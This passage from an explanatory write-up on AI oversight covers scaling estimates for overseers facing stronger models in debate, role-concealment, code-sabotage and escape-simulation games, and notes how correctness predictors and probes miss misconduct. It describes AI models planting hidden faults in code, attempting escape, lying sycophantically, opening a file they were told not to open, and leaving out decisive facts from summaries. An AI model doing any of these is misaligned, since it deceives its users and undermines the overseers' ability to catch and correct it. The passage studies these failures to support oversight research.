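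A model with general ability below $g_1$ can't play the game properly, and ability above $g_2$ brings no further benefit. The slope $\alpha$ between these two points shows how much general ability helps, and it can differ between overseers and opponents. Oversight keeps up with stronger opponents best in games where the slope is steeper for the overseer than for the opponent.

They tested this on four games in which models argued, concealed their roles, planted faults in code or acted out an attempt to escape control. In debate, judges improved with general ability, while debaters' success stayed about the same. In the code game, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. The faults that stronger opponents planted worked more often, though they were no better hidden.

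The researchers then estimated success when trusted models oversee somewhat stronger ones, which in turn oversee stronger ones still. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but it also adds another opportunity to fail. For example, suppose that both slopes are 1, that an overseer is 400 points ahead of an opponent with the same general ability, and that the final opponent's general rating is 800 points higher than the first overseer's.

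| Steps | Chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. A judge who picks sides at random wins half the debates, so debate's rate is barely better than chance. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

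The exact percentages depend on games that simplify real oversight, models prompted to deceive, and the assumption that each model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. The slopes are more useful to a supervisor, because measuring them across several generations could show whether judges or targets are improving faster.

### Correct answers and acceptable conduct

Even a perfect correctness predictor would miss some faults that a supervisor needs to catch. A coding agent might fix a bug correctly by copying the solution from a file its user had told it not to open. A summary might contain only true sentences but omit the one fact that would change the reader's decision. Both answers could deserve a high score for correctness, because the fault lies in how the model got the answer or what it left out.

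Kadavath and colleagues treat truthfulness, calibration and non-deceptiveness as separate parts of honesty, and experiments with probes support this distinction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of truth or lie in Llama 3.3 70B detect that kind almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.95. But probes for factual truth fail to detect sycophantic lying. The two are more closely related in base models than in chat models, which suggests that post-training weakens the relationship.

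A supervisor can turn some questions about conduct into questions with right answers, such as whether a sequence of commands is malicious. Canavan and colleagues' probe detected malicious sequences fairly well, but it needed access to the commands. A predictor given only the final result could have missed the malicious commands, and so could a supervisor who didn't think to check for them.

Serious misconduct may also be rare, in which case a supervisor using a moderately good predictor would have to review many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 command sequences are malicious, and that the scores for safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width. With the probe's AUROC of 0.87, a supervisor who wanted to catch 80 of the 100 would also flag about 22,600 safe sequences, more than 280 for each malicious one caught.
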